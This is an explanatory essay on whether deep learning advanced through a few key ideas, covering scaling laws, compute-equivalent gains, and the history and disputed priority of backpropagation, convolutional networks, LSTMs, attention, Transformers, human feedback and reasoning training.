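# Has deep learning advanced through a few key ideas? The evidence on how often fundamental ideas appear

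## What counts as an idea, and how its effect is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on examples, whereas older methods relied on hand-written rules. Today's chatbots, image recognition systems and coding agents all use it. The field took off after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition competition, and many people in the field trace the progress since then to a handful of ideas. Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), counts four: deep neural networks, language models built on the Transformer (a 2017 network design), learning from human feedback, and reasoning. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says large-scale training on text took off because of the Transformer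 and the discovery that a model's capabilities follow predictably from the data and computing power used to train it. On this view, the rest of the progress came from engineering, data and more computing power.

Clark credits two ideas with making scale effective, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives most of the credit to scale itself. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei said that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot. Four of them are resources or ways of using them: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is a training objective that keeps working as training grows, and the last two concern numerical stability.

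### Three separate claims

The popular view combines three claims that need separate tests. The first is that a few ideas produced most of the gains, the second is that ideas with effects that large seldom appear, and the third is that further progress needs more of them.

How concentrated past progress was in a few ideas is closely related to how rare those ideas were. If four ideas account for most of the progress of twelve years, then big ideas appeared about once every three years. But big ideas could be rare and still account for little of the progress, if hundreds of small tweaks together contributed more. A low rate in the past also need not continue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years, and that an avalanche of fundamental advances could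 conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI doing the research. If he is right, ideas have been rare because people were slow to find them, not because few were left.

People who agree about which ideas mattered in the past can still disagree about whether future progress depends on new ones. Morris accepts that paradigm shifts are uncommon, but he expects the next one to come from a new source of data, perhaps video, rather than a new idea. He argues that the mechanisms behind all four breakthroughs he identifies existed by the 1990s. Someone else could accept the same four breakthroughs but conclude that each produced progress for only a limited time, so progress will stall without a fifth.

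### Networks, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers, applies layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, and outputs a prediction. Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would alter that error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

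A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers also use perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, but the loss cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

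In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Post-training is everything afterwards, including learning from human feedback and reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. "Loss" usually means the loss after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

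Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 400 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a small experiment by current standards.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to describe how loss falls as compute, model size or data grow. A common form for compute is

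L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of training removes, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the remainder shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 for small modern Transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, the part above E. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

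### The compute-equivalent gain

These curves are so flat that differences in loss are hard to interpret, and differences in test scores are no easier to compare. Is a gain of five points on a mathematics test bigger than a gain of five points on a knowledge test? Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed compute as a common currency. Their procedure has four steps:

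1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, using the same C, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved result.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose an old method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method reaches it with 2 × 10¹⁸. The gain is 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5. On a scaling curve with α = 0.093, a gain of 5 lowers the reducible loss by only about 14%, so a substantial improvement can look small on a plot of loss.

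If a new method gives a fivefold gain at every scale, a developer who uses it with 10¹⁹ FLOP gets the same result as the old method would give with 5 × 10¹⁹. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain vary with scale by defining it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. Even if f(10¹⁹) = 5, f(10²⁴) could be 5, 500 or less than 1, and some improvements do grow with scale.

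One weakness of this measure is that the result depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests. They found no gain on many other tests. A single number for the value of human feedback would have to average results like these, so it would mostly reflect which tests were included.

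Measuring an idea by its effect on loss is more stable, but it misses almost all of the effect of reasoning training, which appears on almost every list of key ideas. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports figures that Kaplan published for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and its reasoning successor o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but on an index that combines many capability tests, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

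Some other improvements barely register because the measure counts only operations. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which organizes memory to make training faster without changing the number of operations, and normalization methods whose main benefit is preventing large training runs from breaking down. An improvement that makes an impossible run possible has no sensible compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of compute would have let the old method match the new one's results.

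### Idea, engineering or data

Even with a perfect measure of an improvement's size, someone has to decide whether it counts as an idea. For example, developers filter text scraped from the web, much of it junk, before training a language model on it. They train a small model, called a classifier, to predict which pages will make the language model better, then score every page and keep the best ones. There is a good case for calling this an idea, because someone had to think of using one model to select another's training data, and the method has a compute-equivalent gain like any other. Carrying it out is engineering, since people have to extract the text, remove duplicates and run the classifier over the whole scrape. The result is a dataset, and the network and training procedure don't change.

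Researchers classify work on data differently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, count it as data in their comparison between data and models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also makes data a separate category, one of five alongside the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, optimizations for particular hardware, and changes such as human feedback that do not reduce to efficiency. But Anson Ho, in a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, gives data filtering as an example of a software innovation, alongside rotary embeddings, a method for representing word order in a Transformer. Davidson and colleagues likewise include the cleaning of a scientific dataset in their list of enhancement techniques, with a gain of about 5 on science tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests.

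The border between ideas and engineering is also unclear. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have more parameters without more computation per token. Byrnes treats this as an improvement to the learning algorithm, worth a factor of two or three. Patel and Han group it with innovations that mainly made it possible to use more compute.

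These choices can decide whether progress appears concentrated in a few ideas. Forecasters often call whatever remains after compute "algorithmic progress", and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects that this label counts better data as better algorithms. He would model compute, algorithms and data separately. Yet he considers his own example of a real algorithmic breakthrough, reinforcement learning for reasoning, to be substantially a data breakthrough too. It started to work once pretrained models could solve some problems unaided and so receive some reward to learn from. Morris likewise links each of his four breakthroughs to a new source of data: labelled images, the web, human judgments, and automatic checkers such as compilers. The same history can therefore be counted as four ideas, if sorted by mechanism, or as four datasets, if sorted by what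 those mechanisms made available.

Classifying gains carelessly can also lead to counting the same progress twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back up to 60%. The company could record their work as a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who had already counted the extra chips as running at 60% would count that gain twice by including it.

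The most useful way to separate key ideas from other progress is by their effect on scaling. A key idea is a new method or insight that changes what developers can train or how well training scales, as opposed to tuning, engineering or more resources. Software progress is a broader term for all improvement that does not come from more compute, including better data. Classifier filtering is a borderline case that experiments could settle. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues that pruning a dataset the right way can make loss fall exponentially, much faster than the usual power law. Filtering would be a key idea if it did this for frontier models, but not if it only made compute go three times as far at every size, which would still be very good data work.

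### What each kind of evidence can establish

Historical research can establish who published a method, which parts of it were older, and how long it took before anyone used it at scale. It can tell us little about how large the method's effect was. For example, policy-gradient methods, the basis of today's reinforcement learning for language models, date from 1992, but the date alone doesn't show how much of a 2026 model's ability depends on them.

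Trend estimates measure the total effect of improvements without identifying their causes. Researchers collect models with known release dates, training compute and some measure of capability, then calculate how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed capability has fallen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. That acceleration could come from one new idea, many small ones, better data or larger training runs. Trend estimates also depend on assumptions about scale. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that better software helps small and large training runs equally. If an old idea helps more as runs grow, the method will show steady software progress even in years without new ideas.

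Experiments can estimate how much each idea contributed to a total gain in efficiency. In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component of a training recipe, keep everything else fixed and measure how much more compute they need to reach the same result. Since gains multiply, the shares have to be calculated with logarithms. If one idea cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 and ten tweaks together cut it by a factor of 10, the total gain is a factor of 1,000, and the idea accounts for two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. But real gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a factor of 21.7 when they multiplied the separate gains of the components they tested, but only 7.9 when they combined the components in one model.

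When components overlap like this, the share credited to each depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose method A alone gives a fourfold gain, method B alone gives a threefold gain, and the two together give a sixfold gain instead of a twelvefold one. A is then credited with a fourfold gain if it is added first, but only a twofold gain if it is removed from the finished model. Both measurements are correct, so a claim that one idea produced most of the gains needs to state how they were divided. Experimenters can also measure the contribution of only those components they can rebuild. Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts from other researchers' papers, and they left better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) out of their main totals because the published estimates were too uncertain.

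## Where the ideas in today's models came from

The history of the field provides a list of components to remove in ablations. A current language model is a Transformer that developers train by backpropagation on graphics processors, first to predict text, then to give answers people prefer and to solve problems with checkable answers. The origin of each part can be traced, but most have two or three plausible dates. The choice of date strongly affects how long good ideas seem to go unused and how often they seem to appear.

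### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is valuable because it takes little computation. In a network with a million parameters, testing the effect of changing each one separately would take a million runs for a single update. Backpropagation calculates all million effects in one pass forward and one pass back. As MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) explains, the procedure starts from the error at the output, works out how much each connection into the last layer contributed to it, and repeats the calculation layer by layer back to the input. This made it practical to train all the layers of a deep network together, and every current language model still depends on it.

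Backpropagation is based on the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Control engineers used similar algorithms around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982, and David Rumelhart reinvented it the same year. In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it famous. They showed that the hidden layers of a network can learn useful representations of the data without anyone designing them.

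Interest then faded. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) includes Hinton's recollection that a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at reading handwritten digits, until then a showcase for backpropagation, and that machine learning researchers moved on. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), many still believed before 2010 that deep networks needed pretraining without labels. Schmidhuber led the groups in Munich and Switzerland that developed several of the methods below. In 2010 his team ran plain backpropagation on a graphics processor and set a record on a standard digit-reading test.

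### Convolutional networks, the LSTM and graphics processors

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects edges everywhere. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to 1,000 neurons takes 10 million weights, whereas a 5-by-5 filter has 25. Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic design in 1979, Alex Waibel combined it with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun's team applied it to images from 1989. The design made image recognition practical with networks small enough for computers to train.

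Recurrent networks process sequences such as text and speech one step at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier steps. During training, the error signal travels back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If each step shrinks the signal by 10%, only about 1/38,000 of it remains after 100 steps, so the network can't learn from anything that far back. Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's student, analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. In 1997 he and Schmidhuber published a solution, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It can learn from long sequences because its memory cells carry their contents forward unchanged, while small learned gates control what enters and leaves. Google adopted LSTMs for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015 and for Google Translate in 2016. By then, Schmidhuber writes, they took more than a quarter of the computing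 power that Google's data centres used for running trained networks.

All these networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and for decades researchers did that on general-purpose processors, which are bad at it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains that these processors fetch data through a single narrow channel, so large matrix multiplications leave them waiting for memory. Graphics processors (GPUs) were built to run thousands of simple operations in parallel for video games, and neural networks need much the same. Researchers trained shallow networks on GPUs in 2004, and in 2011 DanNet, a deep convolutional network from Schmidhuber's group, began winning image-recognition contests.

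AlexNet followed in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two gaming GPUs with 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a dataset that Fei-Fei Li's group had released in 2009. It cut the error rate in the ImageNet competition to about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Hooker gives another example of how much GPUs helped. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

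### Residual connections

With GPUs, researchers could afford deeper networks, and they soon found that depth stopped helping. Beyond about 30 layers, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), adding more usually made performance worse. A residual connection fixes this by adding a layer's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Because the layer's output is y = x + F(x), the layer has to learn only the change F(x). If no change is needed, F can go to zero and the input passes through unchanged. In the backward pass, the x term contributes a 1 to the derivative of y, so the error signal can't vanish merely because F's contribution is small. This addition allowed Kaiming He and colleagues to train networks of up to 152 layers in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Their network, ResNet, won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

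### Attention and the Transformer

The first neural translation systems used one recurrent network to encode the source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and another to generate the translation from it. The vector was too small to hold all the information in a long sentence. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, their system scored all the source vectors for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, and used those weights to average the vectors.

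They compared systems with and without this mechanism, which they called attention, on English-to-French translation. The usual measure, BLEU, scores overlap with human translations. When both systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and translation quality held up on the longest sentences. Even an attention system that trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, higher than the system without attention that trained on sentences of up to 50. The conventional phrase-based system still did better overall, at 33.3, though a network that trained for longer narrowly beat it on sentences without unknown words.

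Attention was at that point an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their design, the Transformer, multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one: scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying by V gives every token a weighted average of the values. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", a high weight between "it" and "dog" puts information about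 the dog into the vector for "it".

Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a useful range. With keys of 64 entries, the scores typically have a standard deviation of about 8, and dividing by √64 reduces it to about 1. Without this step, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the error signal through it would almost disappear.

The Transformer's main advantage is training speed. A recurrent network can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the 999th. A Transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once, in a few large matrix multiplications that suit GPUs. Information also passes between any two positions in one step, however far apart. But the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues set a new record for English-to-French translation by a single model after training for three and a half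 days on eight GPUs, and others could now train on far more text in the same time.

Most of the Transformer's parts already existed. It has residual connections around each block, and the 2017 recipe also used a normalization method, an optimizer and a tokenizer from papers of the preceding few years. The new discovery was that attention worked better without the recurrent network around it. Few people outside the field noticed. Three months after the paper appeared, MIT Technology Review asked whether researchers had already gotten nearly everything they could from backpropagation, and suggested that AI might be heading for a plateau.

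### Pretraining and scaling laws

Image networks needed labels that people had to supply, but a network can learn from unlabeled text by predicting the next word and checking it against the actual one. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained an LSTM this way before adapting it to classify documents. OpenAI's GPT did the same with a Transformer in June 2018. Google's BERT, which followed in October, learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. This first stage of training, called pretraining, made it possible to learn from almost any text and then reuse one model for many tasks. Pachocki's post for OpenAI describes what models could do as they grew, from GPT-2 writing coherent paragraphs to GPT-3 picking up a task from a few examples in its input.

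Scaling laws let developers predict how much a larger model would help before they paid to train it. In 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data across several kinds of task. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured scaling laws for language models over many orders of magnitude of compute. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times larger on only about 1.8 times as much text.

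In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that that advice was wrong, and that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on a similar compute budget. One reason for the earlier result was an error in OpenAI's experiments. They had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps, to the length of each run, and this made shorter runs look worse than they should have. As a result, the leading laboratories had spent two years building models that were too large for their data.

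### Human feedback and reasoning training

A pretrained model continues text, and a question is as likely to be followed by more questions as by an answer. Learning from human feedback changes that. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score to the answers they choose. A common version sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

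P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained programs from a person's live approval as early as 2008. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work with deep networks in 2017, by learning the reward from comparisons of short video clips. Its effect on products came in 2022. That year people preferred the answers of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and ChatGPT came out in November.

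Reasoning training replaces the human judge with an automatic check on the answer at the end of a long chain of steps. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024 but published little about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model produces a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

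A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with positive A more likely and those with negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean of r is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every r equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. When DeepSeek trained a model this way without first giving it human examples of reasoning, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

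Millidge argues that this method had to wait for pretrained models that could solve some problems unaided, because it fails when all of a model's answers are wrong. OpenAI similarly says that GPT-4 could already use written chains of reasoning productively, which motivated the company to train that ability directly. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had published a simpler version in 2022, training a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer.

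### Disputes over priority

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the usual histories credit the wrong people. His most concentrated argument is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Munich 1991* (2026), which dates forerunners of the Transformer, pretraining and residual connections to work at Schmidhuber's Munich laboratory between March and June 1991. David Ha, of Sakana AI, writes in the preface that nearly every core building block of today's language models came out of that laboratory in those months.

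The claim about the Transformer is more than a loose analogy. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that one type of attention is formally equivalent to a kind of network from the early 1990s. The argument takes one line. Leave the softmax out, and the output for a query q is the sum of every value v_i multiplied by its score:

Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = W q

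The matrix W on the right is a small network. Another network updates its weights with each new token by writing keys and values into it. Schmidhuber published such a system, a fast weight programmer, in March 1991.

Leaving out the softmax, however, limits how much the network can store. W has a fixed size however long the text is, so new entries eventually interfere with old ones, and Schlag and colleagues derive a limit on its capacity. The 1991 network therefore still had something like the fixed-length bottleneck that attention removed in 2014. The 2017 Transformer keeps every key and value and compares each new query with all the keys, so its computation grows quadratically with the length of the text. Schmidhuber's group had the linear core of the mechanism 26 years earlier, but the form that took over the field differs from it in this important respect.

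His case on residual connections is stronger. In May 2015, seven months before ResNet, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, which carry a layer's input forward through learned gates. *Residual LSTM* (2017) gives their formula as

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

where the gate T decides the mixture. Schmidhuber calls ResNet a highway network with its gates always open. *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024) accepts the formal point but adds that a highway network would seldom reach that state, since every gate has parameters of its own. In the formula above it never could, because the two weights always add up to 1 and ResNet needs both to equal 1; separate gates for the layer and the shortcut would be necessary. Kaiming He and colleagues describe highway networks as concurrent work and object that they had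 not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers. Schmidhuber replies that the two perform about equally well on ImageNet. Very likely the field would have had very deep networks by 2016 without ResNet.

Hinton has conceded most of the dispute over who invented backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports his answer when Schmidhuber attacked the citation for a 2019 prize. Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented the method independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and Rumelhart had not known this history when they published. He claims to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and says this made it popular. Wadhwa's *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point* (2024) recounts how the argument reopened after Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

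LeCun is less conciliatory, and objected in Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber wants anyone with "the germ of an idea" to get credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber answered that dated publications settle priority and that Einstein did not have to build GPS to deserve credit for the theory behind it. Marcus makes a similar complaint about LeCun in *the false glorification of yann lecun*, where he denies that LeCun invented convolutional networks. The dates of Fukushima's and Waibel's work support Marcus on that.

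Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* separates priority from paternity, meaning influence on later work. Linnainmaa has priority, but his thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks, and later researchers in the field did not build on it. Rumelhart has paternity but not priority, because nobody needed to reinvent backpropagation after 1986. Werbos has both, in Liu's view, since he worked it out in 1971 and influenced others once he managed to publish. Liu also finds residual connections in a diagram in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, who never used gradient descent to train his networks.

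Liu's distinction matters for judging how rare ideas are. Several people independently invented backpropagation, or something close to it, so inventing it can't have been the hard part. The field lacked a demonstration that it was worth using, and for many years nobody had the resources to produce a convincing one.

### How long the ideas waited

The table below dates the earliest credibly claimed version of each idea and the first version close to what developers use today. It also gives the year each idea first produced a result that changed what other people built. That year is a matter of judgement, and some entries could move by several years. For example, banks used LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s, long before AlexNet.

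| Idea | Earliest version | Close to today's version | Paid off | Years from earliest | Years from today's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 2012, AlexNet | 42 | 26 |
| Convolutional networks | 1979, Fukushima | 1989, LeCun's team | 2012, AlexNet | 33 | 23 |
| LSTM | 1991, Hochreiter's thesis | 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber | 2015, Google speech recognition | 24 | 18 |
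| Training on GPUs | 2004, shallow networks | 2011, DanNet | 2012, AlexNet | 8 | 1 |
| Residual connections | 1991, in recurrent networks | 2015, highway networks and ResNet | 2015, ImageNet competition | 24 | 0 |
| Attention | 1991, fast weight programmers | 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues | 2016, Google Translate | 25 | 2 |
| Transformer | 1991, fast weight programmers | 2017, Vaswani and colleagues | 2018, GPT and BERT | 27 | 1 |
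| Pretraining | 1991, stacked recurrent networks | 2015, Dai and Le | 2018, GPT and BERT | 27 | 3 |
| Scaling laws | 2017, Baidu | 2020, OpenAI | 2020, GPT-3 | 3 | 0 |
| Human feedback | 2008, Knox and Stone | 2017, Christiano and colleagues | 2022, ChatGPT | 14 | 5 |
| Reasoning training | 1992, policy gradients | 2022, Zelikman and colleagues | 2024, o1 | 32 | 2 |

The median wait is 25 years counting from the earliest versions of the ideas, but only two years counting from the versions close to today's. The first figure can be used to argue that AI still relies on ideas from the last century, and the second that the field adopts new ideas almost immediately.

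Even counting from the later date, backpropagation, convolutional networks and the LSTM took a long time to succeed. All three existed in recognizable form before 2000 but became successful only between 2012 and 2015, probably because they all needed cheap parallel computing and large datasets. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb is that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, a dollar bought about 160,000 times as much computation in 2012 as in 1986. The run of breakthroughs in the early 2010s is therefore weak evidence of how inventive researchers were in those years, since much of it came from older ideas becoming practical.

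More compute also created the problems that later ideas solved. Residual connections were of little use to people who had only enough compute to train a handful of layers. Nobody had much reason to remove the fixed-length vector until neural translation was good enough to try on long sentences. The LSTM's gates and recurrence became a serious handicap only when GPUs made parallel training so much faster. If this is right, several of these ideas appeared when they did because hardware had created the problems they solved, and they may have been fairly easy to find once those problems arose.

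The short waits since 2011 may be misleading. An idea from 2016 that needs the computers of 2036 can't be in the table, because nobody knows yet that it works. The table also includes only successes, so it can't show how many equally good ideas failed for lack of the right hardware.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and "The Hardware Lottery"

Two well-known essays draw different conclusions from this record. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge by a wide margin. He draws his evidence from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods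 won a competition in the 1970s against systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems because it helps at first. Computing power seems fixed during a single project, so human insight looks like the only way to improve. Then the gains level off, computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes their method. He says search and learning are the two techniques that seem to scale without limit.

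Most of the table fits this account. The LSTM, residual connections, attention and the Transformer contain hardly any knowledge about language. They removed obstacles to using more layers, longer inputs or more parallel hardware. Amodei reasons the same way in his list of what matters, which is mostly resources. Convolution fits less well, because it assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, which is human knowledge about images. Sutton lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems retain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised the objection about convolution in *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week of Sutton's essay.

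Hooker's essay finds a role for chance in the same decades of neglect. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for about 30 years, until they benefited from graphics processors developed for video games. Several groups had built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to fund the next version. LISP and Prolog, the favoured AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, were good at logic but cumbersome for neural networks, which helped keep rule-based approaches dominant.

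Hooker's account explains the years before 2012 better than Sutton's does, because the kind of computation mattered as much as the amount. Steadily cheaper computation would eventually have made neural networks practical, but it can't explain how four GPUs replaced 16,000 processor cores within a year.

Hooker fears the same thing is happening to ideas that don't suit today's hardware. Her example is the capsule network, which is designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together. MIT Technology Review presented it in 2017 as Hinton's next big idea. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimized for matrix multiplication. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so nobody will build one for an unproven method. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about alternatives to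 the Transformer. Hardware is now designed around the Transformer, but not around alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps.

Events since 2020 have favoured Sutton. Hooker wrote that returns to larger models were shrinking in many areas, and compared scaling up to building a ladder to the moon. One of her examples was an image network that grew from 21.8 million to 41.1 million parameters but gained little more than one percentage point of accuracy. The Transformer did not run into the limit she expected. Pretraining loss has fallen steadily as language models have gone from GPT-3 to systems that, by OpenAI's account, produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

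Her broader point still holds. She admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but anyone who infers from the short list of successes that good ideas are rare faces the same difficulty. Backpropagation looked like a failed idea in 1995. If capsule networks or something equally unfashionable are in the same position now, they will look like failures until someone has the resources to try them properly.

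## Attempts to list and count the major ideas

Published counts of AI's major ideas range from one to a hundred, mostly because their authors counted different things. A dated list is still the most direct evidence of how often major ideas appear, so it matters whether any of these lists can be used to estimate a rate.

### One breakthrough, four or a hundred

At an event co-hosted by Quartz in October 2018, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, said that AI had made a single breakthrough in its 70-year history, deep learning. He called systems that diagnosed cancer or beat people at Go "mere applications" of it. He expected deep learning to remain AI's biggest breakthrough for years and warned against expecting "a zillion discoveries". His count of one is arguable, since Quartz itself described two ideas merging in 2012: Fei-Fei Li's view that more data mattered more than a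 perfect algorithm, and the Toronto group's neural networks. A year before Lee spoke, MIT Technology Review had also reduced the field to one idea, but it named backpropagation, which it dated to 1986.

Lee's forecast is hard to test because almost any later discovery could be counted as an application of deep learning. The Transformer was already 16 months old when he spoke, and BERT came out the same month, so he arguably missed the next breakthrough while it was happening. But he could reply that a Transformer is a deep network trained by backpropagation, which makes ChatGPT one more application.

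The four breakthroughs in Morris's Freethink essay all fall within Lee's single breakthrough. Morris dates them to AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback with InstructGPT in 2022, and training to reason with o1 in 2024. He argues that none of them needed a new learning principle. AlexNet and the first Transformers used supervised learning, and he traces the loss that language models minimize in pretraining to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Training on human feedback and training to reason both use reinforcement learning, which was in textbooks by 1998.

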